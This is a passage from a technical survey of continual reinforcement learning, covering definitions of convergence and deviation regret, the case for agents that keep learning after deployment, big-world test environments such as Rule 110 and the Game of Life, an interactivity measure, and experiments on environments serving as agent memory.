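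One definition of convergence is based on the agent's behaviour. An agent's *minimal size* at time t is the number of states in the smallest agent that could reproduce its behaviour from then on, in every future that can occur. Suppose an agent tosses coin 1 once, then tosses coin 1 for ever if it landed heads, or coin 2 for ever if it landed tails. At the start it needs three states, one for the first toss and one for each way of continuing. After that toss, it only has to keep tossing the same coin, which takes one state. The minimal size therefore falls from 3 to 1. An agent's behaviour has converged once its minimal size can no longer decrease, and the final value is its *limiting size*.

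An agent that settles on one choice in a slot-machine problem has a limiting size of 1. In an MDP, an agent that settles on a fixed response to each observation needs at most one state per observation.

The minimal size is a whole number that never rises, so every bounded agent eventually converges in this sense, even if it adapts forever. For example, an agent choosing between two coins might keep the same coin after heads and switch after tails. It always needs two states, so its behaviour has converged from the start. But it never settles on either coin, so it is a continual learner relative to the basis of two constant choices. An agent can therefore converge and go on learning under the definitions of Abel and colleagues, although they say that converging often means that an agent has stopped learning.

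The other definition concerns performance. A bounded agent must keep returning to at least one of its agent states. Abel and colleagues compare its expected future performance on different visits to the same state, and call the largest gap from time t onwards its *distortion*. This gap never grows over time, and its limit is the *limiting distortion*. Unlike Dong and colleagues' distortion, which measures differences in the best reward obtainable, this one measures differences in the reward the agent itself will obtain. The agent that changes coins after tails earns 5/7, or about 0.71, per toss in the long run, whatever has happened so far, so its distortion is zero if performance means average reward.

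Abel and colleagues use an environment with two places to show that distortion can persist. The agent can stay or move, and at each step it gains 1 in one place and loses 1 in the other. A Q-learner that keeps a single set of estimates for both places can have the same agent state in either place. If performance means the next reward, its distortion is 2, and more experience doesn't reduce it. An agent in an MDP avoids this problem if its state always includes the latest observation.

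They also state that if an agent in an MDP settles on a fixed response to each observation, its distortion vanishes. This holds if the agent state also records the latest observation, but it fails in their own environment for a one-state agent that always moves. That agent has settled, but its next reward alternates between 1 and −1, so its distortion stays at 2.

Behaviour and performance can converge at different times. If a one-state agent always takes the same action and its reward rises from 0 to 1 at step 10, its behaviour has converged from the start but its performance converges only at step 10. If an agent's reward is always 0, its performance has converged from the start, even if its behaviour keeps changing.

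Finite memory also affects the standard guarantee for Q-learning, which relies on step sizes that keep shrinking towards zero. An agent with finitely many states cannot store infinitely many different step sizes. Abel and colleagues leave open whether a bounded version of Q-learning could have a similar guarantee.

### Evaluating agents when there is no solution

The definition of continual learning no longer assumes a best fixed behaviour, but it still assumes a best agent. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues ask how to evaluate an agent when no optimal solution can be found. They want the field to give up the environment spotlight and to treat learning as adaptation rather than as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. They favour studying agents that keep improving.

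The remaining dogma is the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single number can express every goal. Michael Bowling and others showed in 2023 that this is true only if the agent's preferences satisfy five axioms. One requires a definite ranking, or a tie, between any two outcomes, so people who think that justice and happiness are incomparable violate it. Another axiom excludes some common attitudes to risk. Abel and colleagues don't reject rewards, but want researchers to know what they assume when they write down a reward function.

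Bowling and Elelimy keep rewards and change how to judge an agent. In the full version of *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, written with David Szepesvari and Martha White, they use the term *history process* for an interaction in which each observation may depend on the whole history. After any history h, what remains is a new environment:

e_h(h′, a) = e(hh′, a)

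An agent therefore enters a new "world" at every step, and they judge it by how well it has adapted to the worlds it actually enters. They do this with *deviations*, which are systematic changes to the agent's policy. A deviation might slightly shift all the weights of a network, or replace the agent's policy with "toss coin 2" every time. The *deviation regret* over T steps is

ρ(T) = (1/T) × the sum, over t = 1 to T, of [return from t with the deviation − return from t without it]

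Both returns are expected values over the next H steps, starting from the same history. Discounting restarts at each t so that later worlds count as much as earlier ones. With two coins that land heads 50% and 80% of the time, an agent that picks at random has a deviation regret of 0.15 against "toss coin 2" when H is 1. An agent does well if its regret approaches zero for every deviation in a chosen set. Bowling and Elelimy say that this requires continual learning when the set contains all fixed policies and the environment could be anything.

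### Estimating what would have happened

The agent never observes the return it would have earned under a deviation. Bowling and Elelimy's answer is a standard statistical method called importance sampling, which requires the agent to act with some randomness. Each observed return gets a weight, found by multiplying together, for every step it covers,

(probability of the action under the deviation) / (probability of the action under the agent's policy)

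If an agent tosses each coin half the time, it can estimate the return from "toss coin 2" by doubling its rewards from coin 2 and ignoring those from coin 1. On average this gives ½ × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is correct. Bowling and Elelimy prove that the estimate approaches the true deviation regret in any environment, as long as the agent takes every action with probability at least some c > 0 at every step.

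The estimate can be very noisy over longer horizons. With H = 10, only one stretch of ten tosses in 1,024 consists entirely of coin 2, and that stretch gets a weight of 1,024. In the proof, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows at least as fast as c^(−2H), which is 10²⁰ when c is 0.1 and H is 10. Practical versions of importance sampling can reduce the noise, but the guarantee by itself is of little use for judging long-term effects. The method also requires the agent to keep trying actions it may already have identified as bad.

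Bowling and Elelimy tried the measure on a simulated swimming robot, which they never reset. They trained it with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, for 50 million steps with each of ten random seeds. Every run improved at first but had collapsed after about 20 million steps. For the deviations, they used copies of the agent's network saved at different points in training. Once the agent had failed, the best of these copies would almost always have earned more. The network was therefore large enough to represent a better policy, and the learning algorithm had lost it. A falling reward curve alone wouldn't have shown this. But the experiment covers only one algorithm, with its usual settings, in one environment.

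### Mistakes that deviation regret forgives

A deviation would also change which worlds the agent enters later, but the measure restarts the comparison from each history the agent actually reached. *Policy regret*, by contrast, compares the agent with a policy that had acted differently from the beginning. Bowling and Elelimy defend their choice with a two-state environment. Staying in the starting state gives a reward of 2 per step, staying in the other state gives 1, and switching between them carries a penalty of 10. The discount factor is 1/2, so an agent that never leaves the starting state has a return of 4.

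An agent that has explored the other state can get at most 2, by staying there, because switching back would give −10 + ½ × 4 = −8. If it stays, it has policy regret but no deviation regret. Bowling and Elelimy think it makes little sense to blame the agent later for a step it can no longer sensibly undo. If the discount factor were above 11/12 instead of ½, switching back would be better, and an agent that stayed would have deviation regret.

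This is reasonable for an agent that had to explore to learn, but the measure penalizes avoidable disasters just as little. If a robot wrecks itself beyond repair, no later change of policy would help, so it incurs regret only for the few steps before the accident, and its average regret over a long run shrinks to zero. Bowling and Elelimy suggest slowly lengthening the horizon H, so that an agent stuck somewhere it could leave will eventually incur regret. If it can't leave, they say it is doing the best it can in the world it has reached. Deviation regret therefore measures adaptation and has to be combined with something else wherever mistakes are irreversible.

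Total reward has its own problems as a measure. In another of their examples, an agent that knows nothing about either game makes a first move that leads either to endless rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, or to endless Go against a strong opponent. An agent that happens to choose rock-paper-scissors will earn more than an excellent learner that happens to choose Go, so total reward mostly measures luck.

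### The case for learning after deployment

Other researchers have begun to build on the 2023 definition. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) uses it in a theory of risk-aware agents. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) adds conditions on resources and on how experiments are run, lists ten desirable properties of a continual learner, and states that no known published evaluation shows one agent with all ten. Behdin and colleagues apply the definition to products already in use, focusing on what they call *measurable deployment*, in which an agent has limited capacity but still receives a reward signal after its release. For instance, a program that suggests code can record whether programmers accept its suggestions.

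They argue that such an agent should never stop learning, because no policy it can find will stay adequate. Its own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. Equipment also wears out, people change the agent's goals, and situations arise that nobody foresaw in training. To illustrate wear, they simulated a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. Over 250,000 steps, a learner that kept updating continued to balance the pendulum, while frozen copies of the same learner, saved every 30,000 steps, got worse as the rust built up. In a version without rust, the frozen copies eventually did just as well as the learner that kept updating.

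Their conclusion that the best agent must search for ever doesn't follow from the premise that no policy within its reach is optimal. Suppose a machine needs someone to press a button at the first step and then leave it alone. Neither "always press" nor "never press" is optimal, yet the best agent presses once and then settles on never pressing. A small agent in a world without temporal coherence may likewise do best with a fixed compromise. Besides limited capacity, the argument therefore requires the world to change, from the agent's point of view, in ways that the agent can follow. Wear, shifting tastes and new goals often bring such changes, so the conclusion is plausible for many products, but each case needs its own evidence.

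Two companies have reported gains from systems that keep learning while in use. Cursor's code-completion system handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company releases updated versions after collecting new data for an hour and a half to two hours. Behdin and colleagues report that this training led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. In 2021 the taxi company Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers with passengers and keeps learning from the results. Each match moves a driver, which changes the choices available later. Lyft credits the system with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. The Lyft result is the better evidence, because the company tested the system by repeatedly switching between policies in live use. Cursor's figures don't show how much of the gain came from updating every two hours instead of, say, every month.

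Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is also a legitimate learning rule, so a company and the model it keeps retraining can together count as a continual learner. The remaining disagreement is about who should decide when to update. Behdin and colleagues would leave this to the agent, since engineers may notice a problem late or not understand the domain.

Their opponents answer that engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before releasing it, while an agent that updates itself may change after it has passed its tests. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy can also become unsafe as its surroundings change. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. These precautions are sensible, but the two risks are still not equal, because a learner can fail when its surroundings change and also when it learns the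 wrong thing, for example from a faulty sensor. Behdin and colleagues therefore limit their case to reward signals that the designer can trust.

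## An agent computed inside its own environment

The case for learning after deployment depends on an environment that keeps changing in ways a small agent can follow. Researchers need such an environment to compare learning algorithms, and they have usually made one by altering a fixed dataset at intervals. Kumar and colleagues' scrambled digit images are a typical example.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* gives several reasons why such benchmarks are poor models of a small agent in a big world. The changes are sudden, while most change outside the laboratory is gradual. The usual scores reward an agent for remembering everything, whether or not it will need it. Making a large network larger also soon stops helping. Finally, no agent of any size could predict a new scrambling of the digit images from the history, so even one with unlimited memory has to keep learning, and the benchmark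 cannot isolate the effect of being small.

### Two requirements for a test world

The paper's first requirement is that a larger agent should always do substantially better. Let L(c) be the lowest average prediction error that any agent can achieve if its agent state holds at most c bits of information about the history. An environment is *k-complex* if L(c) shrinks in proportion to

1 / c^k

With k = 1, ten times the memory gives a tenth of the error. This is modelled on large language models, whose errors fall by a similar rule as developers add computing power. Tracking electricity demand and wind speed fails the requirement, because each extra bit spent on a quantity cuts its added error to a quarter. Ten extra bits cut it about a million-fold, which leaves almost nothing to gain from more. The paper calls its requirement "no diminishing returns", but this is true only of the proportional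 reduction in error. If L(c) = 1/c, going from 10 bits to 100 removes 0.09 of error, and going from 100 to 1,000 removes only 0.009.

The second requirement is that the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning, meaning it never stops taking new information into its agent state. A world that always offers something new to learn may not meet this requirement. With the mystery coin, for instance, a one-bit agent that keeps the first toss forever predicts as well as one that always stores the latest. The requirement excludes worlds like this, in which every part of the history is equally informative. Ideally, an agent with unlimited memory would also eventually have nothing left to learn, so that any endless learning is due to limited capacity.

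Researchers can use a world that meets the second requirement to test which algorithms are good at endless learning. Such a world isn't evidence that real problems need endless learning, because its designers chose it to meet that requirement.

### Trying the requirements out

The paper's example is Rule 110, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a table with eight entries determines each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. On an infinite row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation. The experiments used a ring of 32 cells. A neural network took 16 of them as input and predicted their values up to 16 steps ahead. Each run lasted 100 steps and started from a whole number written in binary, which increased by one from run to run.

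For the longer predictions, doubling the network's capacity roughly halved its error, which meets the first requirement with k = 1. Some networks stopped learning too early, and at long horizons they kept learning only when a penalty pulled their weights back towards their initial values.

These results reflect how neural networks learn more than the size of this world. A program that knew how the runs were organised could store the rule in 8 bits, the current starting number in 32 bits and the step in 7 bits, and predict every cell perfectly. Perfect prediction therefore needs at most 47 bits, so the 32-cell ring isn't k-complex. The claim that Rule 110 meets both requirements is about the infinite row, which no computer can hold.

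*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2025) offers a richer test world, based on the online game Agar.io. The agent steers a cell around a dish, absorbing smaller cells and avoiding larger ones. The dish never resets, even when another cell eats the agent. Most of the change the agent faces comes from its own growth, since a bigger cell moves more slowly and sees more of the dish. A cell that grows from a mass of 25 to 2,500 loses about 87% of its speed.

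In the harder versions of the game, policies frozen partway through training got worse over time. Yet three methods designed for continual learning also did badly in the full game, so Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the game is hard for reasons beyond the need to balance old knowledge against new. They make no assumptions about the agent's capacity, and it is unknown whether the game meets either requirement.

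Most researchers still use simpler tests. In October 2026, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* described common experiments as finite series of tasks, often with the boundaries between tasks marked for the agent. Experimenters also tune an algorithm's settings over complete lifetimes, which doesn't help an agent that has only one lifetime.

### The Game of Life as an environment

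Lewandowski and colleagues make the agent part of its environment, so they don't have to impose a limit on it. They illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970.

Life takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. For example, three live cells in a row turn into a column of three and then back into a row. Other patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. Gliders can carry signals, and their collisions can serve as logic gates and memory, so a large enough arrangement of cells can run any computer program.

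Lewandowski and colleagues call Life a *universal-local environment*, universal because it can run any program and local because every cell follows the same rule and depends only on its immediate surroundings. Predicting one cell a single step ahead requires a square of 3 × 3 cells. Two steps ahead takes 5 × 5, and 100 steps ahead takes 201 × 201, or 40,401 cells. They use Life only to show that such environments exist, and don't suggest programming an agent in it. *Creating a Proper Space to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes building agents that live inside an automaton and have to cope with dilemmas there.

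### The agent as a region of the grid

An *embedded automaton* is an agent made of cells. Some cells hold its agent state θ, others its input x, and others its output y. The agent works by two rules:

y = π(x; θ)

θ′ = u(x; θ)

The function π chooses the output, and u updates the agent state. The cells compute both functions by following the rules of the grid, without any outside machine. Each update may take many grid steps.

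A region of n cells has at most 2^n states, so every embedded automaton is a bounded agent. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that such an agent cannot produce. This limit applies to embedded agents of any size, but not to AIXI, which has unlimited computing power. An embedded agent also can't be arbitrarily small, so it can't observe its world in full detail, and the world may take many steps while the agent takes one.

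However, an agent can be smaller than its world and still be large enough for its task. If an agent is alone on an infinite, otherwise empty grid, its world is infinitely larger than it is but contains nothing to learn. Behdin and colleagues cite the result about sequences to argue that deployed agents will inevitably meet situations their policy can't handle, but this doesn't follow, because an agent may never need the sequences it can't produce.

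The main result about embedded automata is that they are equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning agents if the input cells are exactly the surrounding cells that can affect the agent state before its next update. Locality then implies that the next agent state depends only on the current one and on those cells, so it is a function of θ and x, as the rule u requires. The environment state is the whole grid, of which the agent observes only x. The environment is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states, and the agent is a policy with memory acting in it.

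The condition is hard to meet. Suppose an agent's state fills a square 100 cells wide and updates once every 50 steps. The square contains 10,000 cells, and another 30,000 cells around it can affect it before the next update. If only a few of those surrounding cells are sensors, the condition fails, because the others could affect the agent's memory without going through the sensors.

Counting all 30,000 cells as inputs always meets the condition, and Lewandowski and colleagues do this when they later measure behaviour. Everything that reaches the agent is then an observation. The equivalence still holds, but only because damage to the agent counts as a kind of learning. If a stray glider wrecks half the agent's memory, the agent has "observed" the glider and "updated" its state.

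The proof also assumes that only the input and the agent state affect the output cells. This is true if the output cells lie inside the agent's region, where the world can read them, but not if they lie outside it, where other neighbouring cells also affect them. The agent's region is also fixed, so the definition doesn't cover an agent that moves across the grid, as a glider does.

Even where the condition holds, someone has to decide which cells belong to the agent. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that optimal values depend on this choice even in ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose the parcel sorter earns 1 per step if it uses the colour of each parcel and 0.95 if it doesn't, and a small program between the scanner and the sorter discards the colour. The best achievable reward is 1 per step if the program is counted as part of the agent,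 since a better agent would keep the colour, but 0.95 if the same program is counted as part of the environment.

### Measuring the complexity of one sequence

Lewandowski and colleagues use *algorithmic complexity*, also called Kolmogorov complexity, to build an objective that a larger agent can always pursue further. The algorithmic complexity K(s) of a sequence s is the length of the shortest program that prints s and then halts.

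A million zeros have very low complexity because a short program can print them. The first million digits of π look random, but they also have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. A million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of tosses. Fewer than one sequence in 1,000 can be shortened by 11 bits or more.

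Unlike entropy, algorithmic complexity requires no probabilities and applies to a single sequence, such as an agent's single lifetime of experience. The choice of programming language changes it by at most a fixed amount. Its main drawback is that no program can compute it for every sequence.

The conditional complexity K(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when it can read another sequence r. If r is a copy of s, the program only has to copy r, so K(s | r) is close to zero even when s is random.

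### Interactivity

*Interactivity* is the complexity of an agent's future behaviour minus its complexity given the agent's past behaviour:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

"Behaviour" here includes both inputs and outputs, and the future covers a fixed number of steps. The measure is high when future behaviour is complex but predictable from the past.

Consider three agents that walk along a row of 1,000 doors again and again. Each door has a random code of 10 bits. The repetitive agent enters ten zeros at every door. The random agent enters a new random code each time. The adaptive agent enters the code it remembers and, if that fails, tries every code in order until the door opens, then remembers the new one. Suppose ten doors change their codes before the next round. Describing which doors changed takes about 80 bits, and their new codes take another 100. Ignoring small terms,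 the next round looks like this:

| Agent | K(future) | K(future given past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | about 0 bits | about 0 bits | about 0 bits |
| Random | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits | about 0 bits |
| Adaptive | 10,180 bits | 180 bits | 10,000 bits |

The measure separates the adaptive agent from the other two. But if the codes never change, an agent that learned them all long ago and enters them from memory has a future complexity of 10,000 bits and a conditional complexity near zero, so its interactivity is also 10,000 bits. An agent can therefore have high interactivity by using what it has learned, whether or not it is still learning.

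Lewandowski and colleagues state that an agent's maximum interactivity lies between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, give or take a constant. For the lower limit, they describe an agent that stores part of its history, simulates a much smaller agent, and searches all of the smaller agent's possible futures for the best one. The door example suggests that an agent could reach high interactivity more simply, by filling most of its memory with random codes and repeatedly entering them in order.

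The upper limit assumes that the agent generates all its own behaviour, which then can't be more complex than the agent. This assumption fails when the environment supplies the complexity. If every door displays its code on a sign, an agent with no memory can read each sign and enter the code. Its interactivity is again 10,000 bits, and a longer row of doors would raise the figure without any change to the agent. The upper limit holds when the agent observes only its own actions.

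### Estimating interactivity from prediction errors

Because nobody can compute algorithmic complexity in general, Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction error. The agent has a predictor that forecasts a discounted sum of its own later inputs and outputs. Two copies of this predictor follow the agent over its next few steps. The static copy never changes, while the dynamic copy learns from each step as it happens. The estimate is the total difference between their squared errors:

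estimated interactivity = Σ (static error² − dynamic error²)

A predictor that consists of a single number shows how this works. It forecasts that the next action will equal this number, and after each action the dynamic copy moves the number halfway towards what the agent did. Both copies start at 0, and the agent takes four actions:

- If the agent outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, neither copy makes an error, and the estimate is 0.
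- If it outputs 1, −1, 1, −1, the static copy's squared errors add up to 4 and the dynamic copy's to 6.7. Learning makes the forecasts worse, and the estimate is −2.7.
- If it outputs 1, 1, 1, 1, the static errors again add up to 4, but the dynamic errors add up to only 1.3. The estimate is 2.7.

The third agent can't maintain its score by outputting 1 forever, because the predictor soon learns to predict it. Its output has to keep changing, but slowly enough for the predictor to follow. If the output rises by 1 at every step, the dynamic copy's error settles at 2 per step, while a newly frozen copy's error grows from 2 to 3, 4 and 5. The estimate is then 38 for each four-step stretch.

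The estimate differs from the definition because its static copy starts with everything the predictor has learned so far, whereas the definition's first term ignores the agent's past. The estimate therefore measures only what the predictor gains by learning over the next few steps, so it rewards continued learning, which the definition does not. The agent that has learned 1,000 unchanging codes has a true interactivity of 10,000 bits, but its estimated interactivity is zero if its predictor has also learned them all.

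### Why stopping is suboptimal

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent trying to maximise estimated interactivity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. They present these as the two properties of a big world simulator.

The second property follows almost directly from the objective. If the predictor stops learning, the static and dynamic copies are identical, and their errors cancel. Lewandowski and colleagues write that interactivity is then "trivially zero". Any agent that gains anything from learning therefore scores higher than one that doesn't learn. This result is not evidence for the big world hypothesis, which says that endless learning is the best way to pursue many ordinary goals, because the goal here is defined in terms of learning.

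They also argue that the agent's policy has to keep changing, because a predictor could eventually learn a fixed policy's behaviour and then gain nothing more. But a small predictor may never learn that behaviour. Suppose a policy with fixed weights outputs ten 1s, then ten −1s, repeating forever. The one-number predictor can't represent this pattern, so it keeps gaining from tracking the outputs, just as the one-weight learner did on the ring of black and white squares. The estimate averages about 2.4 over each stretch of four steps and never declines. A changing policy might do better, but their argument doesn't prove that it would.

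In the proof for the original definition of interactivity, an agent has stopped learning only if its whole state is frozen, which is a much stronger condition than the usual one. An agent with a frozen state can't remember which door it has reached, so it's not surprising that it loses interactivity. The agent that has memorised every code is still learning by this standard, because its state changes as it counts the doors.

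The objective is still useful as a test, because a benchmark in which stopping always fails can show which algorithms keep going.

### An agent that observes only its own actions

The experiment has no external environment. Each action is a list of 1,000 numbers, and the agent's only observation is its previous action. At every step, the policy network produces a sequence of ten future actions, and a gradient-based method adjusts the network's weights to increase the estimated interactivity of that sequence. The agent then takes one action, and the predictor learns from it. The policy has to produce behaviour that the current predictor would get wrong but could learn to predict along the way.

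The predictor is linear, meaning it multiplies the latest action by a table of adjustable weights. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network. A ReLU network replaces negative numbers with zero between layers, which lets it represent complicated functions. A deep linear network leaves this step out. Both rescale their outputs, so an action can't grow without limit.

The deep ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The deep linear network sustained its interactivity, and its actions formed a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear predictor can follow for a while but not indefinitely. A wave would be expected from the example of the rising output, since bounded actions can't rise forever and must eventually reverse.

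Making the deep linear network wider raised its interactivity slightly, while making it deeper, up to four layers, raised interactivity a lot and made it oscillate more. Lewandowski and colleagues take this as evidence that such networks make good use of extra capacity, and suggest that the larger networks do better because they can change their behaviour more quickly. Adding layers of the same width doesn't let a linear network represent anything new, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single matrix of weights. The gain from depth is therefore evidence about how quickly an agent can adapt, not about how much it can store or represent.

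The comparison between the two kinds of network also has weaknesses. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that the gradient calculation runs through the policy network ten times, so a four-layer network behaves like a forty-layer one. Calculations this deep are often unstable, which could partly explain why the ReLU network failed. The linear predictor probably also favours linear policies. Apart from the rescaling of outputs, the discounted sum of a fixed linear policy's later actions is a linear function of the current action, so the predictor can represent it exactly, which it usually cannot do for a ReLU policy. Repeating the comparison with a more flexible predictor would help show how much of the linear network's advantage comes from better continual learning.

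### Is interactivity useful?

Lewandowski and colleagues propose what they call the interactivity thesis, which they describe as speculative and philosophical: "Interactivity measures a capability for continually adaptive behaviour." Interactivity does not always match usefulness. A smoke alarm that stays silent for twenty years and then sounds once is useful but has almost no interactivity, while a network that generates waves nobody uses has a lot of it.

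They also speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour with that level or less, including behaviour that earns the most reward. If this were true, a researcher could test an agent without an environment and learn something about how well it might do in any environment.

The paper's own experiment suggests a counterexample. Suppose an agent has to press a button when exactly one of two lights is on, and the lights change at random. No linear network can represent this rule, but a small ReLU network can. Yet in the experiment, only the linear network sustained its interactivity.

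Interactivity might be more useful as an addition to an ordinary reward. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that it could encourage an agent to explore by directing it towards experience it can learn from. In an external environment, the agent would first have to learn a model of that environment or learn to estimate interactivity directly. The researchers have not yet tested either approach.

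## Using the environment as memory

A world can hold information that a small agent would otherwise have to store, although in the models described so far a bigger world only makes the agent's task harder. For example, suppose an agent must predict a sequence of bits that is either constant or alternating. The best agent with one bit of memory gets 62.5% of its predictions right. If its screen also showed the previous bit alongside the current one, an agent with no memory could compare the two and predict every later bit correctly.

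In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define one way an environment can serve as memory and test whether reinforcement learning agents benefit from it.

### Notebooks, Tetris and slime

The idea comes from research on *situated cognition*, which holds that intelligent behaviour depends on how an agent uses its surroundings as well as on what is inside it. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the example of the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players therefore often turn a shape on the screen just to see whether it will fit.

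Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up when he needs them. They argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for other people, so it should count as part of his mind. They add that taking away such an aid makes a person less competent, just as removing part of the brain would.

Biologists have tried this kind of removal on a slime mould, a single-celled organism with no brain. It leaves a trail of slime as it moves and avoids places where it finds slime. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments* (2012), Reid, Latty and colleagues put a U-shaped barrier between slime moulds and some sugar. On a clean surface, 23 of 24 reached the sugar. On a surface already coated with slime, which hid each organism's own trail, only 8 of 24 did.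 Without the barrier, the coating made no detectable difference, so it had not simply stopped the organisms from sensing the sugar.

### Observations that guarantee earlier ones

Martin and colleagues define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that the agent made some other observation earlier. Observation o is an artifact of o′ if

P(the agent observed o′ earlier | it observes o now) = 1

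In one example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. She can observe a folded page (A), an unfolded page (B) or something unrelated (C). In her world, she never sees a folded page without having seen it unfolded first, so A is an artifact of B. If a friend sometimes folded her pages, A would no longer be an artifact.

According to their Artifact Reduction Theorem, a history H that contains an artifact has at least one observation that nobody needs for predicting the next one:

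𝕀(O(t+1); H) = 𝕀(O(t+1); H′)

Here H′ is the history without that observation. Suppose a folded page (A) always appears exactly three steps after an unfolded one (B), and Alice has observed C, B, C, C, A. She can drop the B and keep C, _, C, C, A, because the A implies that the missing observation was a B. Several artifacts let her drop several observations, but only if they guarantee different ones.

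The proof assumes that the fold shows when Alice saw the unfolded page, but the definition guarantees only that she saw it at some earlier time. If the fold could be a day or a week old, and the library sends a reminder after a week, Alice still has to remember when she made the fold.

The theorem also counts observations, not bits. Since A determines B, an efficient encoding of the whole history would use no bits on B. An agent needs less memory between the two observations. If Alice won't need her page number until she next opens the book, she can forget it until then. Forgetting it isn't a loss under Kumar and colleagues' definition, because a later observation supplies the information again, as the thermometer did with the temperature.

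### Comparing agents with and without the artifact

Martin and colleagues test whether an agent *externalises memory* by comparing the capacity (number of adjustable weights) it needs with and without the artifact. An agent passes if it earns at least as much reward with the artifact visible as a larger agent of the same design earns without it. In a talk with the same title, Martin (2026) adds the condition that no agent of the same size or smaller does as well without the artifact.

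Martin's argument for calling the difference in capacity memory assumes that reaching a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, and that this capacity can come only from the agent or its environment. The first assumption is doubtful. Switching on the lights in a dark warehouse might let a robot with a small network do as well as one with a large network, even though the lights store nothing about the robot's past.

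The test also needs a version of the environment without artifacts. Martin and colleagues prove that one always exists, because adding a little noise destroys the guarantee. In their experiments they remove the artifact altogether, which is more informative than adding a little noise because a fold that was right 99.9% of the time would still be almost as useful, even though it would no longer count as an artifact.

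### Paths on a grid

The agent moves around a grid of 13 × 13 cells, looking for a goal it can't see. Each cell has its own faint pattern of 8 × 8 black and white pixels. The agent sees its own cell and the eight around it as one image of 24 × 24 pixels. Its only reward is 1 each time it reaches the goal, after which it returns to the same starting cell.

One type of agent uses linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels. It has 16, 64, 256, 400 or 576 weights per action, one for each pixel it can see, so the smaller versions see only a patch in the middle of the image. The other type is a small deep Q-network with two or three layers of 4 to 32 units, which always sees the whole image. Martin and colleagues ran each version 30 times in each setting. They counted a result as externalised memory only if a smaller agent with an artifact did significantly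 better than a larger agent without one.

The table gives the average number of times the linear agents reached the goal. The misleading path heads towards the goal and then veers off, the random path comes from random moves, and the landmarks are shapes such as circles and squares.

| Visible in the grid | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
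| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path 8 steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Agent's own trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

The shortest path had by far the largest effect. An agent with 16 weights per action reached the goal 35 times as often when it could see the path as when it couldn't. With the path, it also reached the goal over three times as often as an agent with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the smaller agent externalised at most 48 weights per action, the difference between 16 and 64. But the smaller agent's average matched that of an agent with 400 weights and no path, which would raise the figure to 384. The measured amount therefore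 depends heavily on which agents one compares.

A longer path helped the smallest agent much less than the shortest path did. The agent would have reached the goal thousands of times if it had followed the longer path exactly, but it got there only 553 times. Larger agents benefited almost as much from the longer path as from the shortest one.

Deep Q-networks gained less from the paths. The largest network averaged 4,179 visits without a path and 4,474 with the shortest path. Networks of every size averaged more visits with the misleading path than without it, but no smaller network with that path significantly outperformed a larger network without it.

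The evidence is weak in the most natural case, where the agent leaves its own trail, a noisy line of pixels that gradually fades. Only one comparison met the test, in which an agent with 256 weights and a trail did better than one with 400 weights and no trail. The larger agent was easy to beat, because without a trail it did worse on average than the agent with 256 weights. Martin and colleagues also report weaker evidence for an agent with 400 weights and a trail, but by their averages it reached the goal slightly less often than one with 576 weights and no trail. The deep Q-network, which relies on a store of past experience, failed to learn a good policy when the trail kept changing.

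### Memory or signposts?

The fixed paths were in the grid before the agent arrived, so the agent can't use them to work out where it has been. But a visible shortest path shows where to go, and even an agent with 16 weights can learn a simple rule that links the shape of the path in front of it to a good move.

Martin and colleagues reply that the agents were not merely following paths, since random paths and landmarks also helped. This is a fair point, but those results suggest that the marks helped by making cells easier to tell apart. Only about 10% of the background pixels are black, so the 4 × 4 patch that the smallest agent sees is completely white in roughly 31 of the 169 cells. Without a path, the agent can't distinguish these cells. The largest linear agent did as well with the misleading path as with the shortest one, as one would expect if it used both as landmarks.

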